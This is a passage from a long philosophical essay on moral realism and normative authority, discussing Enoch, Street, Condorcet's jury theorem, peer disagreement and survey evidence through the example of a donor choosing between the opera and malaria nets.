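James Lenman doubts that people must assume Enoch's facts in order to deliberate. In *Deliberation, Schmeliberation* (2014), he describes "schmeliberation", in which people think hard about what to do using only standards set by their own deepest concerns, such as love, peace, prosperity and country air. They can do this well or badly, and someone who chooses a career badly may end up poor and miserable by standards she fully accepts. In one of his examples, Albert turns on the radio to hear Bach's Mass in B minor because listening to such music is part of the life he wants, not on a whim. Schmeliberation feels just like deliberation, so how deliberation feels can't show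 that people need Enoch's facts. Lenman adds that if Enoch stopped believing in them, he would go on making decisions much as before.

Enoch anticipated this problem. He says that the more he builds into deliberation, the more plausible it is that deliberation requires such facts, but the less plausible it is that people can't rationally give up deliberating. As McPherson and Plunkett note, Enoch has raised a version of this dilemma against constitutivists. The donor may have to think about what to do, but it is much less clear that she has to think about it as a realist would.

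Sepielli raises a different doubt in a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, the 2011 book in which Enoch develops the argument. A straight stick looks bent in water, but someone who knows about the illusion isn't committed to believing that the stick is bent. In the same way, it may seem to the donor that there is a fact about where her money should go, but if she thinks this appearance is an illusion, it doesn't commit her to believing that there is such a fact.

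McPherson and Plunkett dispute the first step. They imagine that Hallie has taken a drug that lets her believe whatever she chooses. A tone-deaf demon sings to her and threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. Hallie ought to make herself believe it, but she has no evidence that it is true. McPherson and Plunkett think that needing a belief in order to deliberate may likewise be an excellent reason to keep it, but doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

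Enoch replies that everyone has to trust some methods without independent evidence for them. Scientists infer that electrons exist because electrons best explain what they observe, and they can't show that this kind of inference is reliable without using it. Enoch thinks they are entitled to use it because creatures like us can't rationally give up trying to explain things, and he claims the same entitlement for deliberation. Sepielli finds it more natural to say that explanations deserve trust because the world is suited to explanation, and he sees no sign that it is suited to deliberation. Worsnip also rejects the analogy, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*. If electrons are part of what actually explains a reading on an instrument, then electrons exist, but people could need to believe in reasons to deliberate even if there were no reasons.

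This seems to be the weakest point in Enoch's argument. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to repair it by arguing that creatures like us need to believe in these facts to be successful inquirers. This connects the belief more closely with finding the truth, and it fits well with another argument for realism, which compares reasons to act with reasons to believe.

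### The comparison with evidence

Most people think that the medical evidence gives everyone a reason to believe that smoking causes cancer, including smokers who would rather not believe it. Realists use reasons of this kind to defend reasons to act:

1. Critics say that authoritative reasons to act would be very strange, that nobody could detect them, or that a person with different standards could ignore them without making a mistake.
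2. They could say the same about authoritative reasons to believe.
3. So anyone who rejects authoritative reasons to act on these grounds must also reject authoritative reasons to believe.
4. But there are authoritative reasons to believe.
5. So these complaints don't show that there are no authoritative reasons to act.

Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument. It removes some objections to realism but doesn't prove that there are any moral facts.

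In June 2025, people argued about this comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum. A blogger called Bentham's Bulldog had defended moral realism in a post titled *Debate: Morality is Objective*. Chappell agreed with him and wrote that, just as some things are true and worth believing, some are "good and worth desiring". Peter Wildeford replied, "good according to what standard?" He accepted that there are facts about which actions best satisfy a given value system, but he couldn't see how there could be facts about which value system to have, except by the standards of another value system. He said the rules of chess don't prove that there is "One True Game".

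Chappell answered that standards of evidence aren't like the rules of chess. If an evil demon will punish everyone if you play chess well, you have no good reason to play well, and you make no real mistake by playing badly. If the demon will instead punish everyone if you believe what the evidence supports, you have an excellent reason to take a pill that makes you irrational. But you would still be irrational after taking it, because the threat doesn't change what the evidence supports. So at least one kind of standard applies to people whether or not they accept it.

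Wildeford then suggested that beliefs have a built-in goal of representing the world accurately, whereas morality has no built-in goal. Chappell replied with an old puzzle about the colour "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and discovered by 2030, or blue and discovered later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the prediction that emeralds discovered in 2031 will be green and the prediction that they will be grue, and therefore blue. People making either prediction can be aiming at the truth, so that aim alone can't tell us which prediction is more reasonable. Chappell thinks it was reasonable in 2025 to expect green emeralds, even if the later ones turn out to be blue.

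Wildeford called this "a highly effective reply" and accepted that he also had to treat reasonable belief as relative to a goal, though one that almost everyone shares. He still asked what could make a standard "really" warranted, and Chappell didn't name anything further. Chappell thinks that even if two people have reached their most basic standards and can't persuade each other, they can still disagree about which standards are warranted. If so, the donor can know exactly which choice is best by the standard of the impartial good and which is best by the standard of her attachments, and still wonder which standard she should follow. Wildeford thinks she would have to be asking about some further standard, such as what she would endorse on reflection.

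Chappell has the better argument about emeralds, but Wildeford's final position is consistent. He can deny the fourth step of the argument and say that someone who expects grue emeralds is making a mistake only by standards that nearly everyone shares. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, reports that the common response to such a view of evidence is to call it "crazy talk". But according to *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015), Sharon Street accepts the view and has argued that realism about reasons for belief is false.

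Wildeford also argued that nobody can discuss anything rationally without using standards of evidence, whereas we can easily describe worlds with very different moral standards. This difference is real, but it doesn't give standards of evidence the authority that realists have in mind. Enoch's point about the grudging patriot applies here too, because people may be unable to give up a standard that has no authority over them.

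### Whether such facts would be too strange

J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that moral facts would be "queer". According to Kantymir, he argued that facts which could guide action by themselves would be too mysterious to be plausible, and that people would need an equally mysterious way of knowing them. A rock can be heavy or wet, but it is hard to see how "to be done" could be a feature of anything in the same way.

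Bentham's Bulldog replies that the world is full of strange things. A bachelor can't be married, and this isn't a fact about any physical object, since it would be true even if there had never been a universe. Parfit similarly compares moral truths with mathematical ones, which people discover rather than invent. Scanlon thinks each subject has its own standards for what exists, so reasons need to meet the standards of good thinking about reasons and don't also have to exist in the physical world.

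These comparisons answer anyone who thinks that only physical things are real. They don't fully answer Mackie, who thought it would be strange for a fact to have authority over people who don't care about it. The fact that seven is prime doesn't require anyone to do anything. Facts about evidence are a better comparison because they seem to have this kind of authority, but a critic who shares Street's view of evidence will think realists have only found a second example of the same strange thing. The argument then depends largely on how strange such facts seem, and people disagree about that. Mackie's question about how anyone could know moral facts is more serious, and evolution makes it harder to answer.

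### Whether evolution leaves realists relying on luck

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. People all over the world think that they have reason to stay alive, to help their families and to return favours, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Creatures that thought they had reason to attack their offspring would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that they should help their young and repay those who groom them. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that certain things were called for, rather than complete moral judgments, and that these tendencies shaped the judgments people made once they had language.

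Realists believe that there are also truths about value which don't depend on any of these attitudes. Street asks how the two are related:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value.
2. Either this influence has some relation to the independent truths about value, or it has none.
3. If it has none, evolution has pushed our judgments in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Most of them are then probably mistaken, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were right.
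4. If there is a relation, it would have to be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths. But this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and it adds nothing to say that they were also *correct* to care.
5. So realists can't give a good account of how people's values relate to the truth.

Street stresses that her argument depends on evolutionary claims that are partly speculative. The basic idea is hard to deny, however, and it shows a difference between values and ordinary perception. An ancestor who correctly saw a leopard in a tree was more likely to survive because the leopard was there, but nothing similar seems to explain why people value their children.

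Enoch thinks the challenge for realists is to explain why people's moral beliefs match the moral truths. He answers that survival, or something closely connected with it, is good. Evolution tends to produce creatures that value what helps them survive, so if survival is good, these creatures will value some things that are good, even though goodness had no influence on their evolution. Lenman objects that Enoch has to regard this match as a happy accident, and Enoch concedes something like that. Lenman also finds the argument circular, because creatures who evolved as we did would inevitably think survival is good whether or not it was.

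Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid relying on any one moral assumption by considering both possibilities for a claim such as "pain is usually bad". If it is true, evolution happened to push us towards the truth. If it is false, many of our values probably are mistaken, and a realist should accept this. Either way, he concludes, Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. This seems right as a defence of the view that there are moral facts, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether the claim is true.

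Bentham's Bulldog suggests that evolution made people intelligent and that they then worked out moral truths by reasoning, as they did with mathematics. He notes that many people think strangers on the other side of the world matter as much as those nearby, a belief that a struggle for survival seems unlikely to produce. If he is right, the critic's concern for distant children is better supported than the common view that family comes first. But people have to start reflecting from some set of values, and Street thinks evolution has already shaped those. Love of opera isn't on her list of evolved values either, so the donor could claim the same advantage for it.

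Street's argument therefore undermines the critic's confidence more than it undermines realism. There may be a fact about whether the donor's values are mistaken, but the critic has to explain why his own values are a good guide to it.

### Facts that leave people unmoved

Even if there is such a fact and the critic knows it, the donor might hear the critic out and still want to give to the opera. Lance Bush, another participant in the forum debate, wrote that he wouldn't care about objective goods even if they existed. It can seem pointless to insist that a fact gives someone a reason if it could never guide her.

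Realists reply that Bush is describing what motivates him, not what he has normative reason to do. A man who ignores all the evidence that the earth is round still has good reason to think that it is. Enoch also argues that facts about reasons can guide people indirectly, through their beliefs about those facts. A donor who came to believe that she had more reason to buy nets might well buy them. If she never believes it, the fact has no effect on what she does, but realists would count that as her mistake.

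This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade followers of Williams. They think the round-earth example is misleading because anyone who forms beliefs is trying to get things right, whereas the donor isn't trying to promote the impartial good. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, notes that conclusions about what is good should ideally lead to action, unlike conclusions in science. A realist therefore needs to explain why discovering a moral fact should settle what to do.

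Naturalists are realists who think that moral facts are natural facts, in roughly the way that water is H2O, and that they can cause things to happen. On Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is morally right is roughly what people would approve of if they were fully informed and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. Such facts can help explain events, such as unrest that follows when a society ignores one group's interests. They are not queer in Mackie's sense. But Railton accepts that a person whose own aims and interests are unconnected with these facts may have no reason to heed them.

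If Railton is right, it may be a fact that the donor's gift is morally worse than buying nets, as the critic says, even if everyone in her town denies it. The donor could accept this fact and still ask what practical relevance it has, as Bush asks about naturalist theories in general. On this kind of realism, moral criticism is true or false but doesn't have authority over everyone. Parfit, Scanlon and Enoch want facts that have this authority, so they have to face Mackie's objection directly.

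### What realists can say about the opera donor

On their view, the donor's values can be coherent and still mistaken, like those of the man who doesn't care about his agony on Tuesdays. If she sees no reason at all to help a child at risk of dying from malaria, nearly every realist will say she has missed one, because it is hard to think of a plausible account of reasons on which a child's life counts for nothing. Realists can call her concerns mistaken as well as her actions. If a child's life is more worth caring about than an opera season, her preference for the opera is mistaken even in a year when she sends the $5,000 to Borno out of duty.

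But perhaps she sees a reason to help and thinks giving to the opera matters more. Then the critic has to show that she has weighed the two wrongly, and realism implies only that there may be a right answer. If Singer's stronger principle is correct, she almost certainly ought to buy the nets. If the correct account lets people favour what they love within wide limits, as common morality does, she may keep giving to the opera, and the critic is mistaken.

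## Whether disagreement is evidence of mistaken values

On a realist view, the donor's critic still has to show that she has weighed the opera and the children wrongly, and he might point to how many people disagree with her as evidence. Their disapproval can't make her values wrong, but it might be a sign that they are. A doctor has no authority over what a patient does about a lump, but the patient has good reason to worry less if the doctor says it looks harmless. The donor could likewise treat effective altruism, or her town's opinion, as evidence about what is worth caring about.

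A doctor's opinion about a lump is good evidence because there is a fact about what the lump is, and doctors get such facts right more often than patients do. A second opinion adds almost nothing if the second doctor just signs the first doctor's notes without examining the lump herself. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about majority votes that depends on much the same conditions.

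### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same better-than-half chance of being right. The members judge independently, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the probability that any other is. Condorcet's theorem is that the majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

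If three people are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong). So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one person alone. With 101 people, about 61 are right on average, and the majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which happens about 2% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

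Copying does almost as much damage. The encyclopedia describes a model in which each person in a group copies an opinion leader with some probability. The table applies this model to a leader and 100 others, all of whom are right 60% of the time when they judge for themselves.

| How the 100 others judge | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Always for themselves | 98% |
| They copy the leader one time in ten | 90% |
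| They copy the leader one time in five | 72% |
| They copy the leader half the time | 60% |
| They always copy the leader | 60% |

If people in a crowd think for themselves half the time and copy a leader the other half, the crowd is no more reliable than the leader. When the leader is wrong, the copied votes outweigh the correct ones.

The size of the majority matters too. Each independent vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 1.5, and votes on opposite sides cancel out. A vote of 51 to 50 therefore gives only as much evidence as a single vote, while a vote of 56 to 45 makes the winning answer about 99% likely if the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand.

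### Whether common norms or a close-knit movement meet the conditions

Even if the donor's neighbours voted by secret ballot, their votes would be correlated, and so not independent, if they had gone to the same schools, heard the same sermons and read the same newspaper. Theorists can restore independence in their models by holding these shared influences fixed. But some shared influences make people wrong more often than right, so the assumption of competence fails instead. The encyclopedia calls this a "fundamental tension" between the two assumptions. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a more cautious theorem that allows for it. Their theorem implies that a very large group is only about as reliable as the influences its members share. If a town's upbringing steers people right on seven moral questions in ten and wrong on the rest, the majority will be right about 70% of the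 time, however many people vote.

The first opponent of slavery in a slave society faces a majority of this kind. Her neighbours have grown up with slavery and may profit from it, and polling more of them would make the majority even more likely to be wrong.

Agreement among dozens of societies seems to be better evidence that a value is correct, since many of those societies had little contact with each other. But if Sharon Street is right, natural selection pushed all of them toward similar values, so their agreement may provide far less independent evidence than their lack of contact suggests.

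A movement like effective altruism has some advantages over a town because its members argue in public and many of them know a great deal about malaria. This makes them good witnesses about what $5,000 can do. But they are hardly independent on what matters most. Many have read the same few authors, and Law and colleagues found that they endorse impartial helping more strongly than the general population does. If people join because they already rank the impartial good first, their agreement that the donor should do so is fairly weak evidence for that view. If they came to rank it first after joining, they may have been following each other.

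People seem to take other people's opinions into account when they make moral judgments. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of research in psychology and neuroscience, people judge a moral issue with more confidence when they perceive a consensus about it. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment with 135 real-life dilemmas. Each participant gave a verdict on two of them, then learned how controversial the dilemma was, how certain other people were, or both, before giving a final verdict. A control group did a different task between verdicts. Controversy and group certainty jointly shaped participants' judgments. A participant who changes her mind after learning what others think may be behaving sensibly, but treating her new verdict as independent evidence would count the others' opinions twice.

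Competence is harder to check in ethics than in medicine, because ethics has no test like a biopsy, which can show that a doctor was wrong. Admirers of utilitarianism sometimes cite Jeremy Bentham, who argued in the eighteenth century that sex between men should not be a crime. Most people reading about this today would count it in utilitarianism's favor, but someone who thinks Bentham was wrong would not. A donor therefore has strong reason to trust effective altruists about how well bed nets work, but only weak reason to trust their majority view on the value of opera.

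### Disagreement between equals

She might learn more from a single friend who has thought about the question as carefully as she has. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One concludes each owes $43, the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. On the conciliatory view, both should become much less confident, because neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake.

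Thomas Kelly has defended the opposite view. If one of the friends added up correctly, her correct arithmetic supports her belief better than the mere fact that she reached an answer, and her friend's mistake doesn't remove that support. This seems true, but it is of little use to them at the table, because the friend who made the mistake also thinks her arithmetic is correct.

Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, applies the conciliatory idea to morality. He argues that disagreement from a thoughtful and morally respectable person is in itself a reason for self-doubt, even for someone who has already considered that person's arguments and found them unconvincing. This goes further than the common view that disagreement should make people re-examine their moral views, but can be disregarded if they find nothing wrong. Most moral judgments rest on abilities that nobody can prove reliable,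 such as a sense that something is obviously wrong, or a knack for applying a principle to a messy situation. People who recheck a judgment use the same abilities again, so they may repeat the same mistake. A colour-blind man who wants to know whether his socks match would do better to ask someone else than to look again.

Some people will object that mature adults should make up their own minds about right and wrong. Nguyen agrees that there is something bad about obeying other people on moral questions. But he thinks using their disagreement to test one's own judgment is almost the opposite of obedience, because the point of the test is to get morality right.

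It is less clear who the donor's peers are. Adam Elga pointed out in 2007 that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has reason, from their own point of view, to think the other a poor judge of such matters. If the donor and her critic also disagree about whether people may favour their friends and whether beauty matters for its own sake, each can say that the other is bad at this kind of question. This reply is sometimes fair, but Caligula could also use it to dismiss everyone who objects to torture.

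If the critic counts as her peer, he has to doubt himself as well. Their disagreement then shows that at least one of them has probably made a mistake, but not which one. Nguyen thinks self-doubt should lead people to act with restraint, which is good advice for someone about to punish a heretic. The donor can't follow it so easily, because she has to do something with the $5,000, and keeping it would satisfy neither her nor the critic.

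### Deferring to others about what matters

Perhaps a person should simply believe someone wiser about what is right. In Elizabeth Harman's *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019), a teacher named Kevin asks Lois, a more experienced colleague, whether to fail a student with troubles at home. She replies that it would be wrong. Harman thinks Kevin can come to *know* this, even if Lois gives no reasons. Yet many philosophers find such moral deference troubling, although few would object if Kevin trusted a mechanic about his brakes.

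Alison Hills and Sarah McGrath have suggested that a person who defers does the right thing without grasping what makes it right, so her action may have less moral worth. Elizabeth Harman replies that even if this is so, Kevin could still have the knowledge. Someone who knows they are bad at hard moral questions may act more responsibly by asking than by working out an answer alone. It can also make sense to defer to people with experience one lacks. In another of Harman's examples, a lecturer thinks that black students were silly to occupy the university president's office, until a black student describes daily life at the university and says that they were right. For the same reason, the donor might give more weight to a nurse who has worked on a malaria ward in Borno than to a dozen philosophers.

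Harman also suggests, speculatively, that true moral testimony can give people knowledge but that false moral testimony can never justify them in believing it. Whether a belief is justified depends on all of a person's evidence, and she holds that ordinary life gives everyone plenty of evidence for the moral truth. Carl, a member of a Mafia family, believes that only loyalty matters morally, and kills a shopkeeper who won't pay for protection. But Carl knows what pain is like and has plans for his own future, which is evidence that other people's pain and survival matter too. On this view, the donor has always had evidence that the children's lives matter, but she doesn't deny that they do. She needs to know how much they matter compared with other things. On that question, Harman's claim would support whichever of the two is right, but wouldn't help either of them find out who that is.

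Deference also has a limit when the question is what to care about. A person can believe a friend who says a film is very funny and still not laugh. Likewise, the donor could accept the nurse's view that the children matter more and still care more about the opera. She would have a new belief about her values without having changed them, and she would now fall short of a standard she accepts.

### Testing principles against judgments

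Moral philosophers mostly test their views by another method, which John Rawls named reflective equilibrium and adapted from Nelson Goodman's account of how people justify rules of logic. Someone starts with the moral judgments she is most confident about when she is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain, then looks for principles that would explain them. She can revise any judgment or principle. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up whichever she finds less credible on reflection, and she continues until everything fits.

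Suppose the donor is sure that she must save the child in the pond even if she loses this year's gift by doing so. She explains this by the principle that people must always save a life when it costs them no more than $5,000. But that principle would forbid her to support the opera while there is malaria to prevent, and she is fairly sure that she may support it. So she limits the principle to people nearby. That limit looks arbitrary in the case of the hiker who can pay by phone to stop a distant boulder, so she drops it. Next she tries the principle that everyone must give a fair share of what they have to saving lives, and more in an emergency that falls to them alone, but may spend the rest as they like. This fits her judgments about the pond, the boulder and the opera, though it requires her to send something to Borno first.

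In a broader version of the method, people also consider rival theories, the arguments for them, and facts about where their own judgments come from. The donor can then weigh the considerations behind the critic's disagreement. Nguyen would add that even after weighing those considerations, the donor should count the disagreement itself as evidence.

Peter Singer complained in 1974 that reflective equilibrium treats moral judgments too much like scientific data, when many of them may be left over from discarded religions or from customs that once helped a group survive. If so, a principle that fits them all will repeat their errors. The donor's confidence that she may support the opera could be one of these leftovers, but so could her confidence about the pond. Defenders can reply that people can only start from what seems true to them, and that Singer's own argument would persuade few people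 without the pond. The worse problem is that a coherent eccentric such as Caligula can use the method too, starting with different judgments and ending with consistent principles in favour of torture. The method can therefore expose mistakes in a person's outlook, but two people can both apply it correctly and still disagree.

### Which views of value can use disagreement as evidence

The donor can treat disagreement as evidence only if she thinks there is something for people's judgments to be right or wrong about. Realists can accept this most easily, though disagreement also causes trouble for them. If there is one moral truth and people disagree deeply about it, many of them must be systematically wrong, and the truth begins to look out of reach. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Reality and the Empirical Sciences* describes the philosopher Thomas Pölzler's reply to this argument.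 He thinks existing studies don't show the right kind of disagreement, because people who disagree about morality may also disagree about the facts, be biased, or reason badly. The opera donor and her critic were invented to exclude these possibilities, which is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from them about real disagreements.

Constitutivists can also treat other people's opinions as evidence, because whether agency commits people to valuing each other has a correct answer, as a question in mathematics does. The donor could reasonably take the long dispute over Korsgaard's argument as a reason not to rely on it.

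Subjectivists judge the donor's values by what she herself would care about after reflection. There is usually a fact about that, but strangers are poor judges of it. Her sister, who has known her for forty years, is a better judge than a large group of effective altruists who don't know her. Michael Smith's view is an exception. On his view, all rational people would end up with the same desires, so what others want after careful reflection is evidence of what she would want.

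On the simple view that a group's norms settle what is right, the majority's acceptance of a value makes it right, so it isn't evidence of a separate truth. Condorcet's theorem applies only when the correct answer doesn't depend on the vote. According to the encyclopedia, that answer can be socially constructed if society constructed it beforehand. A newcomer could therefore learn a town's norms by asking around, but a reformer who already knows them would learn nothing new.

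Expressivists take an intermediate position on whether disagreement is evidence of mistaken values. Someone who admires people for being informed and sensitive can worry when such people disapprove of her values, but on an expressivist view, calling them good judges partly expresses that admiration. Error theorists think no answer about values is correct, so they don't treat disagreement as evidence of which answer is correct.

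### What people think disagreement shows

Psychologists have asked ordinary people whether one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) first asked 50 Princeton undergraduates how far they agreed with each of 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and whether each statement was true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then picked a few statements that each student felt strongly about, including two ethical ones, and told the student that an earlier participant had disagreed. The student had to say whether the other person was surely mistaken, whether possibly neither of them was, or whether the student might be the one mistaken.

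Goodwin and Darley counted a response as fully objective if the student treated the statement as true or false and thought that somebody was mistaken. Half of the 100 responses about ethics were fully objective. In a second experiment, they asked 71 Princeton undergraduates and five students from a nearby seminary whether there could be a correct answer, and 107 of 152 responses (70%) were fully objective. On average, participants treated ethics as much more objective than taste and nearly as objective as fact.

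The averages don't show how much answers varied between issues. In the second experiment, 83% of participants thought there could be a correct answer about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for a holiday, 51% thought so about whether it is good to give a significant part of one's income to charity anonymously, and 22% thought so about abortion. Only nine of the 76 participants gave the same answer for every ethical statement. The 70% therefore describes how people regard the moral claims they feel strongest about, and we probably can't infer much from it about opera and malaria.

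Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, argue that asking whether one of two people who disagree must be mistaken makes respondents look more realist than they are. If the two people come from the same culture, a cultural relativist, who thinks that moral truth depends on what most people in a culture believe, will say, like a realist, that one of them is mistaken. So Pölzler and Wright added a second scenario, in which the two come from different cultures and each agrees with most people in their own. They also offered a wider range of answers, taught participants the difference between moral claims and claims about morality, and used only statements that the participants themselves considered moral.

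Pölzler and Wright surveyed 172 Americans, 98 from an online marketplace for small jobs and 74 from the College of Charleston, and kept 117 after removing people who rushed, failed checks or copied their explanations from the internet. Of the responses, 77% were anti-realist about morality in general and 89% were anti-realist about particular issues. Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist and none was consistently realist. Much of the difference from earlier studies came from the change of method. When Pölzler and Wright counted as realist everyone who said that one of two people from the same culture must be wrong, as earlier researchers had done, realist responses about particular issues rose from 11% to 40%.

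Their criticism of the older question is convincing, but their own estimates of realism may be too low. Most of their tasks offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones, so careless participants would tend to look anti-realist. The lessons may have influenced people, and the list left out extreme cases such as murder. The responses also suggest that only 2% of Americans are realists about racial discrimination in hiring, which is hard to believe. The students found the material difficult, since only 35% sorted all the practice sentences correctly at the first attempt. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright 2019), a review by the same two researchers, concludes that studies have generally found people to be objectivists about some moral issues and not about others.

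Some of these answers may reflect manners more than metaethical views. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of what people think of those who call morality objective or relative. Participants saw relativists as more tolerant, more empathic and better company, and objectivists as more serious about morality. When participants tried to impress someone, their answers depended on whether that person shared their moral views. But merely telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it is unclear how much concern for reputation affects what people ordinarily say. If it does, a man who tells the donor that "there's no right answer" may only mean that he doesn't want to quarrel.

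These studies matter to a common argument for realism, which says that because people experience morality as objective, it probably is, unless someone shows otherwise. If people don't experience it that way, the argument fails. Realists can reply that the argument depends on what people assume when they deliberate and argue, not on what they tell a researcher.

### What philosophers think

Most professional philosophers, however, favour moral realism. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* describes a survey that put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* reports that 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Among atheists, 59% were on the realist side, so religious belief doesn't explain the majority.

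Condorcet's theorem is the wrong tool for these figures because it assumes that people judge independently and are each right more often than not. If each philosopher met those conditions and were right 60% of the time, a lead of this size would put the odds in favour of realism at a number roughly a hundred digits long to one, which is more certainty than anyone should have in metaethics. But philosophers read the same books and learn from one another, and people who suspect that ethics has no answers may be less likely to spend their lives studying it. It also isn't obvious that philosophers are right more often than not about a question on which their profession has disagreed for so long.

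The philosophers may not have been answering the same question. The forum comment *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"* expresses confidence that they interpreted it differently, but scepticism that their interpretations were radically far apart. A realist of Railton's kind, who thinks some people may have no reason to care about moral facts, gives the same answer as Enoch, who thinks everyone has such a reason.

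David Bourget and David Chalmers claim much less for their survey than a jury theorem would imply. In remarks quoted in Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* (2021), they say that it may help future historians, and that philosophers already appeal to claims about what their colleagues think when deciding which views to take seriously. The results can correct such claims. Anyone who tells the donor that educated people gave up on moral truth long ago is mistaken about the people who study it for a living. But a philosopher can be a moral realist and think the donor's gift to the opera is admirable, so the 62% figure for realism doesn't show that 62% of philosophers think she is wrong.

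Effective altruists may be less inclined to realism. In *Informal Poll on Moral Realism Among EAs at EAG Bay Area*, Birnbaum (2025) describes how he and a friend asked about 50 people at one of the movement's conferences whether they were moral realists. Roughly twice as many said no as said yes, though the poll was small and casual. A critic who rejects realism, as most of them did, can't also tell the donor that the movement's agreement is evidence of a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks.

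## Whether any standard has authority over the rest

Suppose the donor rereads Singer's essay and accepts that morality requires her to send this year's $5,000 to a malaria charity. She and her critic now agree about morality, but she still loves the opera and can ask whether she ought to do what morality requires. The critic needs an answer to that question if his criticism is to have authority over her, but some philosophers think there is no answer.

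### Sticky Situation

McPherson (2017) introduced the best-known recent version of this question in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*. In the case, called Sticky Situation, a person is torn between staying to help, as morality requires, and taking the money and running, which prudence, or self-interest, favors.

If you were that person, another standard, such as honour, wouldn't seem to help. If you learned that it would be honourable to stay, you would have one more thing to consider, but you wanted something that would settle the matter. Perhaps it always pays to be good, and you would be wrong to think there was a conflict. But McPherson only has to assume that people can intelligibly believe in such a conflict and wonder what to do about it.

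Many philosophers also hold that when morality and prudence conflict, people ought to do what morality requires. If "ought" meant "morally ought" here, the claim would be trivially true, and if it meant "prudentially ought", the claim would be trivially false. But the claim seems open to debate, so "ought" apparently has another meaning.

It is hard to say what that meaning is. In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do* (2023), Olle Risberg considers someone who asks which of two "oughts", the moral or the prudential, she ought *really* to satisfy. He finds the question unclear because she really ought, morally, to do one thing and really ought, prudentially, to do the other.

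### The case against a privileged standard

Evan Tiffany argued in 2007 for deflationary pluralism, the view that there are many standards and none is superior to the rest. On this view, the critic is right that the donor morally ought to buy nets, and her friend may also be right that, given her attachments, she ought to support the opera. She has to choose one, but there is no further fact about which she ought to choose.

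Baker gives several reasons to suspect that no standard has authority over the rest, although he presents himself less as a believer in this view than as someone who wants philosophers to be more demanding of themselves. One is that children come to feel bound by the rules adults punish them for breaking, and may later mistake that feeling for a property of the rules.

The feeling also differs between standards. Immoral behaviour provokes anger and guilt, whereas people find it very hard to believe something they can see the evidence doesn't support. Someone with no sense of beauty is missing out, and may slightly annoy others. Someone who ignores her own interests risks harming herself. Perhaps these standards have no single property in common, and each matters to people in its own way.

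Baker's most serious argument is that nobody can explain what authority is without using another "ought". Suppose a dinner host makes racist remarks. Morality requires a guest to confront him, while etiquette requires her to change the subject. Most people would say that morality wins, but the argument that this explains nothing goes roughly as follows:

1. "Morality wins" doesn't mean that it is polite to confront the host after all. It seems to mean that the guest ought to follow morality and not etiquette.
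2. Every "ought" belongs to some standard. If this one belongs to morality, it shows only that morality recommends itself, and etiquette presumably recommends itself too.
3. So the claim needs an "ought" that belongs to neither of them, an overall "ought".
4. But then the guest has three standards where she used to have two. By the overall standard she ought to follow morality, and by the standard of etiquette she still ought to follow etiquette.
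5. If someone says that she ought to follow the overall standard, we can ask which standard *that* "ought" belongs to. If they say that the overall standard is the one with authority, they are using the word they were supposed to explain.

In *Mere formalities*, Wodak (2018) quotes a later paper in which Baker says that the original conflict came from "too many oughts, not too few", so adding another ought is an odd way to resolve it. Baker also asks what people mean by the metaphors that morality "trumps" etiquette or has more "force". If nobody can explain them, he doubts that people have a coherent concept of authority.

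His argument depends on the claim that every "ought" belongs to some standard. He admits this is an assumption, though he isn't sure anyone can avoid it.

Pluralism is also hard to accept in practice. Wodak describes a real pimp, Kevin, who lived by what he called the rules of the game. When Lois, a woman who worked for him and whom he respected, disobeyed him, he slapped her repeatedly and broke a pool cue across her back. He knew that this was immoral, but the rules required it. On the pluralist view, beating her was a mistake by moral standards, and letting the matter drop would have been a mistake by the pimps' standards. Pluralists can still sincerely call him cruel. But most people want to say that he followed the *wrong standard*, and pluralists can say that only by appealing to yet another standard.

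### One scale for all reasons

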